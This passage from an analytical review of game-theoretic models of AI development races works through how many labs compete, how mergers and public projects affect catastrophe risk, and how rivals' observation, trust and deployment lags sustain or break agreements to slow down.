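| Full-speed risk of 25%, κ refitted | 25% | 3.8% | 69% | 44% |

The level of risk matters far more here than the length of the takeoff. At the researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, the calibrated race isn't an equilibrium, so its division of blame between the contest and the hazard externality doesn't apply. If the full-speed risk were below about 4 percent, even the labs' joint optimum would be faster than 50 percent research, because the value of a month at 50 percent would be less than r.

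### Constant effort, fixed safety and missing losses

The model's labs also have fewer choices than real labs. A lab would probably prefer to move quickly while its systems are weak and slowly near the end, where most of the danger lies, but a constant research share doesn't allow this. The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of rules that fix a share of computing power, because most of the extra time these rules provide comes at fairly low capability levels.

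Gan also has to hold the safety share down by assumption, because customers' payments don't enter the payoff and a lab free to choose would move computing power from customer service into safety research. The resulting risks may be too high.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, suggests how much these two restrictions matter. It considers a single lab that begins with a period of pure safety research and then follows the full-speed path. The lab's computing power has grown by then, so it needs a smaller share for capabilities and can put the rest into safety. It finishes within 30 months with a risk of 8 percent, even though safety research is less productive than in the three-lab calibration. With a constant research share and 5 percent for safety, the best common rule lasting 30 months leaves a risk of 47 percent. The 69-month takeoff is therefore a poor estimate of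 how long a cautious takeoff has to last. It also depends on computing power doubling every six months for nearly six years.

Setting D = 0 makes the labs less careful. If each lab's additional loss in a catastrophe were as large as its expected stake, every hurdle would halve. Without refitting κ, the racing hurdle would be about 4.1 percent a month, and the labs would choose about 7 percent research. The risk would be about 46 percent, still far above the risk under the common rule.

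The ranking of the cases is more reliable than the numbers. A racing lab's hurdle is higher than the common rule's for any positive r, κ and prize, so racing is faster whenever the value of a month rises with research. That condition fails if safety knowledge doesn't grow, in which case delay only adds danger. The finding that restraint by one lab helps little also seems fairly robust if the labs contribute similar hazards, but not if the lab that slows down is responsible for most of the danger. The claim that the contest is the main problem is less secure, because it depends on a high full-speed risk.

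Even the common rule is designed for the labs' benefit and leaves out losses to everyone else. At the pace it sets, delaying one more month would still lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.24 percentage points. People outside the labs would want that extra month if a catastrophe would be more than about 425 times as bad for them as waiting a month for the technology.

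## Judging whether more developers mean more risk

Gan's main calibration has three labs. In a model, adding a fourth can make the race more or less dangerous under the same equations, depending on what the modeller holds constant. That could be the industry's total resources, each developer's resources, each developer's hazard, or the total hazard at a given effort.

### What stays fixed

The earlier example had memoryless progress, a hazard of λ = x² for each developer, r = 0.03, W = 1, L = 0.5, D = 0 and no cost of effort. Its two developers each chose an effort of 0.554, and the probability of catastrophe was 35.7 percent. The table shows several ways of adding a third and a fourth developer.

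| What stays fixed | 2 developers | 3 developers | 4 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's effort, at 0.554 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| The industry's total effort, at 1.108 | 35.7% | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| Each developer's hazard function, x² | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.3% |
| Total hazard at a common effort, 2x² | 35.7% | 50.5% | 60.2% |
| Each developer's hazard function, under joint control | 10.9% | 9.1% | 8.0% |

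In the first row, nobody responds to the newcomer, and the risk doesn't change because n cancels out in this kind of race. In the second row, the developers share a fixed supply of something that limits effort, such as chips. Each would like to go faster than its share allows, so dividing the supply among more developers slows each of them down, which makes the race safer because the hazard is convex.

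In the third row, the ordinary equilibrium, developers choose their effort freely and the claim is true. Adding rivals lowers V, the value of the race to each developer, from 0.47 with two developers to 0.33 with three and 0.25 with four. A lower V leaves a developer with less to protect and more to gain from winning, so effort rises from 0.55 to 1.03 and then 1.52.

Under joint control, adding developers lowers the risk instead. A single developer would choose an effort of 0.173, with a risk of 14.8 percent. Three developers acting together would choose 0.1 each, so each works more slowly and safely, but their total effort rises to 0.3 and the technology arrives sooner. A coordinated group benefits from an additional developer because it can spread the work more thinly, which developers in a race have no reason to do.

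The fourth row shows how strongly developers can respond when a third joins the race. Each developer's hazard falls by a third at any given effort, so the risk would fall to 27 percent if they all kept their effort at 0.554. But they raise it to 1.53, which brings the risk back to 50.5 percent. They respond this strongly because effort is free and developers lose only the race in a catastrophe. With D = 1 and each developer's hazard function fixed, the risk rises much less, from 16.5 percent with two developers to 20.9 percent with three and 23.5 percent with four.

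### When another rival makes the race safer

The claim can fail even when developers choose their effort freely. If L is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the risk is 14.8 percent with one developer, 13.8 with two, 13.2 with three and 12.9 with four. Losing is then so nearly as good as winning that developers hardly compete, and the advantage of spreading the work is larger than the effect of rivalry. The two effects balance at

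L = (1 + √r)/(1 + 2√r)

which is 0.87 here, whatever the number of developers. Below that value more developers raise the risk, and above it they lower it. At L = 0.1 a third developer leaves no finite equilibrium at all, because each developer would always want to go faster.

Whether more developers mean more risk also depends on how their hazards combine. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh compare two developers with a monopolist when the total hazard depends only on the leader's technology. The two developers advance the technology at least as far as the monopolist would, but no further than the level at which a developer would stop if it expected its rival's technology to stand still. These two levels are the same if a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage by which a developer's own progress raises its profit, and the second developer then adds no risk. The upper limit also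 applies to more than two developers if they all see immediately when one of them stops.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study developers that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a developer's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk but delays arrival. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers causes a larger share to go to speed, which raises what they call "conditional doom risk", apparently the probability of catastrophe given that somebody reaches AGI.

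This is the opposite of the second row in the table above, although both cases have a fixed pool. In the table, the pool has only one use, so a developer with a smaller share has to slow down. Here, a developer can keep its speed by spending less on safety.

A much simpler contest than theirs, with no time dimension, is enough to show the mechanism. Each of n equally large developers spends a share f of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. Under winner-only risk, the winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability f. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe costs every developer 1. In equilibrium

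f = (n − 1)/(3n − 1)

and each developer's expected payoff is (1 − f)/n − f. The table also gives results for a second version, in which every developer can cause a catastrophe with probability f, independently and whether or not it wins.

| Developers | Winner-only: speed share and risk | Winner-only: payoff | Every developer: speed share | Every developer: risk | Every developer: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
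| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 14% | 27% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 14% | 37% | −0.16 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | 13% | 43% | −0.29 |

The contest also reproduces the paper's finding that above a critical number of developers, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Under winner-only risk, that number is three. With four developers, each expects −0.09, but one that quit while the others continued would expect −0.27. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work, Dziuda says a catastrophe would affect developers whether or not they took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

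In the contest, a developer's safety depends on the share of its budget that it spends on safety. If safety depended on the amount spent, splitting the pool among more developers would also leave each with a smaller safety programme, and the risk would rise faster.

When losers can also cause the catastrophe, each developer in the contest is again more careful, but the total risk is higher and the payoff turns negative with three developers instead of four. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, a pause by both sides can become the only equilibrium in more cases.

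Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues probably model risk from the winner only. The phrase "conditional doom risk" suggests this, and Fudenberg and Koh describe the paper as adding market structure to Armstrong and colleagues' game, in which only the winner's system is dangerous. Neither point is conclusive, so it would be unwise to cite the result as evidence about accidents at losing developers.

The critical number also affects policy on computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk changes sign at the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few developers, because each can then increase both speed and safety. A cap on computing power could therefore increase risk in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of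 competitors and supporting those that remain.

### Two ways of adding a lab to Gan's model

Each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power rather than drawing on a shared pool. The table compares Gan's averaged-hazard version, which keeps the total hazard fixed when all labs have the same research share, with the summed-hazard version, which keeps each lab's hazard fixed. The hurdle is again the monthly reduction in hazard that a racing lab requires to accept another month of delay. Figures marked "about" are interpolated between Gan's published results.

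| Labs | Total hazard fixed: hurdle | Research share | Risk | Hazard per lab fixed: hurdle | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% | about 34% | about 55% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% | about 43% | about 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% | 7.5% | about 34% | about 87% |

With total hazard fixed, all of the increase in risk comes from the labs' behaviour. When a fourth lab joins, each lab counts a quarter of its hazard instead of a third, and it has one more rival to take the prize from. Risk stops rising at four labs only because of the 95 percent limit on research.

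If the hazard per lab is fixed, labs slow down slightly as their number grows beyond three. Each lab has a smaller chance of winning, so a month's head start adds less to that chance, but the lab keeps its ordinary business, worth L, whoever wins. The total risk still rises because there are more sources of danger. If each lab's research share stayed the same, a fourth lab would raise the risk to 84 percent, and the slowdown lowers that by only about one percentage point. Gan finds that the total risk rises with every lab added from one to five, but describes this as a numerical result, not a general theorem.

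The slowdown also depends on the assumption that each newcomer brings a new business worth L, which makes the prize a smaller share of the labs' combined value. If newcomers instead took customers from the existing labs, leaving the total value unchanged, the hurdle with four labs would be 9.2 percent instead of 8.0, and the labs would speed up. This second assumption seems more realistic for a market in which labs sell similar products to the same customers.

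### Mergers

If more developers mean more risk, consolidation should reduce that risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare, but only in some environments.

Suppose that two of Gan's three labs merge, combine their computing power in one project and continue to spend half of it on research. By Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff, the larger project finishes in 14.4 months instead of 18. The effect on risk depends on what the hazard attaches to:

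- If it attaches to the project, the merged lab is one source of danger instead of two, and the risk falls from 75 to about 64 percent.
- If it attaches to computing power, the merged project is twice as dangerous as an ordinary lab moving at the same pace. It also moves faster, with less time to learn about safety, so the risk rises to about 80 percent.

Both figures leave out any change in behaviour. In the second case, the merged lab would itself produce about 70 percent of the total hazard. This gives it a much stronger reason to slow down, so the risk after it responds could well be below 75 percent.

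The example with λ = x² and L = 0.5 can include how developers respond to a merger. Suppose that two of three developers merge and keep both businesses, so that the merged developer receives 1.5 if it wins and 1 if it loses. The risk falls from 50.7 percent to 29.0 percent if it runs both projects and to 29.5 percent if it closes one. The merger lowers the risk because the merged developer has more to lose and the two original developers no longer race each other. With only two ordinary developers, the risk would be 35.7 percent.

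A merger is therefore more likely to reduce risk if the merged developer keeps the value of both businesses and can choose to slow down. If it gains computing power but still has a close rival and little to lose, the second case in the list is a real danger.

### A cautious public entrant

A government could also run its own project more carefully than private developers run theirs. UChicago Harris reports that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

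In the simple contest, the result depends on whether the public project is added to the private developers or replaces one of them. Suppose it has the same resources as each private developer and spends only 10 percent of them on speed.

| Who takes part | Risk, winner-only | Risk, every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Two private developers | 20.0% | 26.5% |
| Two private developers and the public project | 19.8% | 34.3% |
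| One private developer and the public project | 13.3% | 22.1% |

When the public project joins under winner-only risk, it sometimes wins with a safer system. But the private developers respond to the extra rival by raising their spending on speed from 20 to 22 percent, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. If every developer can cause a catastrophe, the public project adds another source of danger, and total risk rises considerably despite the project's caution.

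When the project replaces a private developer, the remaining private developer cuts its spending on speed, to 15 percent under winner-only risk. This fits another finding in the UChicago Harris account, that a company's competitors should slow down too if it can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach.

Gan's model shows a similar pattern at much higher levels of risk. As shown above, extreme caution by one of the three racing labs lowered the risk from 75 to 57 percent. But if an equally cautious lab joins two racing labs, each with its own fixed hazard, the risk rises from about 55 to 57 percent.

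If hazard depends on computing power, it also matters where the public project gets its chips. Taking chips that less careful private developers would otherwise have used puts them under a more careful developer's control, much as when the public project replaces a private one. Using newly made chips adds to the total that can cause an accident.

The race also partly determines the number of developers. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) models a winner-takes-all contest in which teams have to invest in research to compete, and finds that only the most competitive teams take part. A strong public project might therefore replace a weaker private developer by driving it out. But a project that spends little on speed poses little threat to its rivals, so a government that wants its project to replace a private developer may have to take one over.

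## Letting developers observe and respond to each other

In the equilibrium models so far, each developer chooses its effort once. This leaves out an important reason for a developer to slow down, which is that its rivals will see it and slow down too. When one of Gan's three labs nearly stopped its research, the other two settled on different constant levels of effort, but no lab could change its speed during the race in response to the others.

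People who run AI companies think about such conditions. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. By September he was calling for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that leaders of other American AI companies soon supported him. In two papers, Fudenberg and Koh study when developers would hold back without a government to enforce it. Both models have two developers, set D = 0, and assume frontier hazard, so only the more advanced developer's technology creates danger.

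### When to stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, each developer advances one level of technology per unit of time until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. A developer that has stopped still earns profit from what it has built, but a rival that continues will erode that profit.

Suppose the rival has already stopped and the remaining developer earns a profit of π per unit of time. If it stops too, it keeps that profit forever, which is worth π/r. If it first continues for a short time dt, its future profits rise by a fraction a dt, where a is the proportional gain in profit per level. With probability λ dt, though, it loses them all. Continuing therefore changes the value of its position by

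(a − λ) × (π/r) dt

so the developer continues while a is greater than λ. The discount rate doesn't affect the decision, because the gain and the loss apply to the same future profits. It would matter if the catastrophe also cost the developer D. The developer would then continue only while a is greater than λ(1 + rD/π).

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two developers compete for customers. A developer at level x receives a share of a prize worth e^(0.3x), and its share is e^x divided by the sum of e^x for both developers. The hazard is 0.2e^(0.4x). When both developers are at the same level, advancing raises a developer's profit at a proportional rate of 0.3 through the larger prize and 0.5 through a larger share. The table applies the stopping rule to this case and two others.

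| Who decides | Gain at the stopping point | Level reached | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers, jointly | 0.30 | 1.01 | 22% |
| A monopolist | 0.43 | 1.91 | 44% |
| A developer whose equally advanced rival stands still | 0.80 | 3.47 | 78% |

The last two rows are the lower and upper bounds mentioned earlier, which hold in any equilibrium if developers see each other's decisions immediately. The monopolist here is a developer whose rival never gets past level 0. The monopolist goes further than the joint optimum because it still gains by taking customers from that rival.

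The lower bound holds because, by assumption, a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from advancing. The last developer to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The two can't stop together earlier than the monopolist would, since either would prefer to continue alone.

The upper bound comes from backward induction. At level 3.47, a developer whose rival had stopped would stop too, because the hazard has caught up with its gain. Each developer knows this about the other. If one stops at that level, its rival will see this and stop immediately, so neither falls behind and the danger ends. If it continues instead, it can do no better than if its rival had stopped, and in that case it would already prefer to stop.

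In a contest like this one, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both developers reach the upper bound. If customers respond much more strongly to a technological lead, one developer stops before the other and neither reaches the bound. The race therefore stays finite when developers observe each other perfectly, but the risk of catastrophe can still be 78 percent, compared with 22 percent under joint control.

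These results also depend on the danger ending when development does. In an extension, the hazard stays at its peak after both developers have stopped, as it might if they kept running their most advanced systems. Stopping then no longer removes the existing danger, so only the increase in the hazard counts against continuing. A developer continues while its gain exceeds λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the increase in the hazard per level. In the example, with r = 0.1, this threshold never rises above 0.4, while the gain for two tied developers is 0.8, so there is no longer an upper bound.

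### When news travels slowly

A developer that stops first is worse off if its rival takes a long time to notice, because the rival pulls ahead and the danger continues in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh let news of the stop arrive at random at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω.

Suppose that each level raises a developer's own profit at a proportional rate α = 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate β = 0.25. The hazard is constant at λ = 1, and the discount rate is r = 0.1. Since the hazard exceeds α, a developer wants to stop if its rival stops. In units of current profit, stopping together is worth 1/r = 10, and racing forever is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18. Stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never notices and so keeps racing.

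Stopping first is better than racing forever if the news arrives at a rate above

rα/(λ − α + β)

which is 1/15 here, or an average delay of 15 units of time. This is surprisingly long. With a hazard of 1, the chance that the rival hears the news before a catastrophe is only about 6 percent. That is enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The same formula implies that a more dangerous technology makes it easier for a developer to stop first, since it has less to lose by giving up the race.

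If news is slower than this, racing forever is an equilibrium, although in other equilibria both developers stop. If it is faster, both developers eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second. With an average delay of 0.1, stopping second instead of first is worth about 0.6. Each developer loses about 7.5 per unit of time while both keep racing, so holding out for much longer than the delay isn't worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh prove, under some conditions on profits and the hazard, that with fast enough news the expected overshoot beyond the upper bound is at most proportional to the average delay.

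### When a rival may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever it observes. They call a developer rational if it responds to incentives, and they define a developer's trust as the probability it assigns to its rival being rational.

How much trust matters depends on how the developers arrange to stop. Suppose they agree on a date, the average delay is 2, and the other numbers are as before. Each developer is tempted to carry on until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting for confirmation is worth 5.45, which is 4.55 less than the 10 from keeping to the date. If the rival never stops, waiting is better by 0.44, the difference between racing and stopping alone. Keeping to the date is therefore best if the probability that the rival is rational is at least 8.7 percent (odds of 0.44 to 4.55).

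Without an agreed date, one developer has to stop first. Compared with racing forever, stopping first gains 2.07 against a rational rival and again loses 0.44 against the other kind, so it is worthwhile only if trust is above 17.4 percent.

| Trust | Equilibria when the average delay is 2 |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Neither developer ever stops |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational developers may stop immediately or race forever |
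| Above 17.4% | Racing forever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium |

At a trust level of 50 percent, two rational developers race forever with a probability of at most 4.4 percent. But there is also a 75 percent chance that at least one developer will never stop, and in those cases a catastrophe is eventually certain. The numbers in the table are low because this technology is extremely dangerous, so they are a poor guide to how much trust a real agreement would need.

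A modest improvement in monitoring could undermine an agreement that depends on every developer stopping on the same day. At a trust level of about 8.3 percent, rational developers can stop on an agreed date if the average delay in news about each other is above 2.3. If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe, because each developer would get confirmation soon enough to be tempted to wait for it. Below 0.56, news arrives fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

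### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* drops the assumption that stopping is permanent. Each developer can choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. As before, there is danger only while the frontier is above the safety threshold, which rises at a speed g below 1. A developer's profits again grow with its own capability at a proportional rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

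Fudenberg and Koh call advancing at full speed "racing". Two developers at the threshold can also "pace", which means advancing with the threshold at speed g and avoiding all danger. In a race, the frontier pulls away from the threshold, so the hazard can rise over time. The effective hazard, λ_eff, is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard.

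If both developers pace, each one's profit grows at the rate g(α − β). If both race, it grows at α − β, but they also face the hazard. In units of current profit, the payoffs are

pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

racing: 1/[r − (α − β) + λ_eff]

If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth more than pacing, and no equilibrium can keep the developers pacing. A developer that races from the threshold leads the frontier, so even if its rival holds back, it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much profit. It can therefore secure the racing payoff.

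If the rival will race regardless, a developer that paces gives up 1 − g units of capability per unit of time, each worth α, without slowing the rival. Racing is the better reply if the effective hazard is at most **(1 − g)α**. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, of the two, only pacing remains an equilibrium.

In the paper's example, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, and its effective value is 0.9. Each developer's payoff is 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But if a developer with a small lead paces while its rival always races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time and the leader then has to race. The leader's payoff is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing immediately. Which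 equilibrium occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

Racing gives developers nearly the same payoff as pacing, although pacing is safe and a race has an 80 percent probability of catastrophe within one unit of time. This risk lowers their payoff by only 14 percent because, at a discount rate of 3, income one unit of time away is worth only 5 percent as much as income now. Modellers should therefore report the probability of catastrophe alongside the payoffs.

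Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs and favours pacing overall, but it doesn't always rule out racing. If the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes the race less dangerous, and racing can remain an equilibrium even when g is very close to 1.

Developers can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever once either of them stops pacing. If the hazard can never exceed (1 − g)α, this threat is credible and sustains pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. But if developers could misread each other's progress, a false alarm would start a permanent race.

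Cooperation between developers isn't necessarily safe, either. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which two developers take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept danger that pacing would avoid.

### The longest deployment lag

A developer can respond only to progress it can see. In the extension with hidden capabilities, a rival sees each new capability only when its developer deploys it, after a lag L. A developer that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race unnoticed for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if its rival then races too.

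The calculation is simplest if the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Let R be the racing payoff and let

K = r − α + βg + λ

A developer that cheats would receive 1/K if its rival never noticed. With a lag of L, it receives

1/K − e^(−KL) × (1/K − R)

With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, K is 2.4. The payoff from cheating rises from 0.345 if the rival notices immediately to 0.417 if it never notices. It reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, at a lag of 0.61, so pacing is an equilibrium only up to this lag.

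| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a developer would pace even if it expected its rival never to notice cheating. At lower hazards, its decision depends on how long the rival would take to notice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening this lag by having an outside evaluator such as METR track progress inside each company, which could allow pacing without changing the technology or the developers' motives.

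The lags in the table can't be compared with real delays in releasing AI models. If r = 3 stands for 3 percent a year, one unit of time is a century, so the limit of 0.61 is about 61 years.

### Replacing frontier hazard with summed hazard

Under frontier hazard, a developer that stops alone does not reduce the danger while an equally advanced rival continues. Under summed hazard, stopping immediately removes that developer's share of the danger, and a developer that races alone faces less danger than it would in a joint race. These differences change several conclusions.

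Fudenberg and Koh prove that the model in *Racing to Ruin* still has an upper bound if the hazard rises with the number of active developers. The bound depends on the hazard from one developer working alone, because the proof relies on when the last active developer would stop. In the contest example, if each developer has the original hazard of 0.2e^(0.4x), the bound stays at level 3.47, but two developers that both went that far would face a 95 percent risk instead of 78 percent. If each has half the original hazard, so that the total in a joint race is unchanged, the bound rises to 5.20, and two developers that both reached it would face a 97 percent risk.

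Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse delayed news or trust under summed hazard, but the payoff formulas suggest that both can become irrelevant. The table uses the earlier example, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1.

| What happens | Frontier hazard of 1 | Summed hazard, 1 each | Summed hazard, 0.45 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The developer continues after its rival stops | 1.67 | 1.67 | 20 |
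| Both race forever | 1.18 | 0.54 | 1.33 |
| The developer stops and its rival never does | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.25 |

Under frontier hazard, a developer wants to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues, so information about the rival and trust in it matter. When hazards are summed and each developer contributes 1, a developer does better by stopping whatever its rival does, so it needs neither information nor trust. When each contributes 0.45, a developer does better by continuing whatever its rival does, although both would gain if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and because stopping is permanent, a developer that has stopped can't punish a rival for continuing.

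With constant hazards and profits of this form, a developer stops if its own hazard is above α and continues if it is below α, whatever its rival does. Other profit functions could restore a range of hazards in which its choice depends on its rival's, but a modeller who believes that hazards add shouldn't assume that the results on monitoring and trust still hold.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, three steps of the proofs use frontier hazard:

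- **The guaranteed racing payoff.** A developer that races from the threshold faces the danger of a joint race whatever its rival does. Under summed hazard, it faces less danger if its rival holds back.
- **The follower's best response.** In the pacing equilibrium, a developer that has fallen behind races to catch up, since this adds no danger. Under summed hazard, it adds danger whenever the follower is above the safety threshold.
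- **The payoff from cheating under a lag.** The cheating developer's capability alone determines the hazard, even after its rival responds. Under summed hazard, the danger increases when the rival joins the race.

The paper doesn't work out the summed case, so the results here are inferred from its payoff formulas, again with a constant hazard above the threshold. The lower cutoff still applies to the total hazard, because the worst response a racing developer can face is that its rival races too. The upper cutoff applies to the developer's own hazard, because pacing removes only that hazard. If developers see each other's progress immediately and sustain pacing by threatening to race, then with two identical developers and the example's numbers, racing and pacing are both equilibria at total hazards between 0.5 and 2, instead of between 0.5 and 1.

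| | Frontier hazard of 0.9 | Summed hazard, 0.45 each | Summed hazard, 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.263 |
| One cheats and its rival never notices | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.417 |
| Longest lag at which pacing holds | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

If the total hazard in a joint race stays the same, adding the developers' hazards together makes pacing more fragile. The cheating developer faces only half the danger until its rival responds, so the longest response lag that pacing can survive falls by two thirds. If each developer instead has the full hazard of 0.9, cheating is as dangerous as before, but the race that follows is twice as dangerous. That stronger threat lets pacing survive a longer lag.

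### Dynamic races with danger from both sides

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Either state can cause the disaster, but research itself is harmless. The risks don't simply add, because the state with the more powerful version acts first and the other acts only if that attempt fails without causing a disaster. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random.

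The order makes a large difference to the total risk. Suppose two equally advanced states both deploy their most powerful versions, and the second attempt happens only if the first fails harmlessly. Each attempt has a 17 percent chance of disaster and, as in the draft's numerical example, a 5 percent chance of failing harmlessly. The total risk in that period is 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.17, or 17.9 percent. If both attempts always took place and were independent, it would be 31 percent. The second state adds less than one percentage point, so this model is closer to winner-only risk than to summed hazard. Stafford and colleagues expect their main results to hold if the stronger version no longer reduces the other state's chance of causing a disaster, but they don't prove it.

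States in this model respond to each other's knowledge, and safer technology can make them deploy sooner. When one state leads and neither strongly dislikes losing, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which both wait. An improvement that reduced the chance per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the risk over the whole race. A state that is slightly behind can be the more reckless one if it strongly dislikes losing and sees cutting corners as its only chance of winning.

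*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another preliminary draft, comes closer to summed hazard. In every period, each state that does research has an independent chance of causing a failure, and each failure harms both states. When both do research, they cause twice as many failures on average as one would alone. But failures don't end the game, so a reckless rival can't destroy a state's whole future with a single failure.

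The states can avoid this race with a deal like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even when neither state can fully verify what the other is doing. They also explain that paying the laggard to stay out may fail, because once it has fallen far enough behind, it can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. Sharing technology preserves the laggard's ability to make that threat.

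Whether both states accept the deal can also depend on the size of the lead. In one example, they accept it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to race because it is likely to win anyway.
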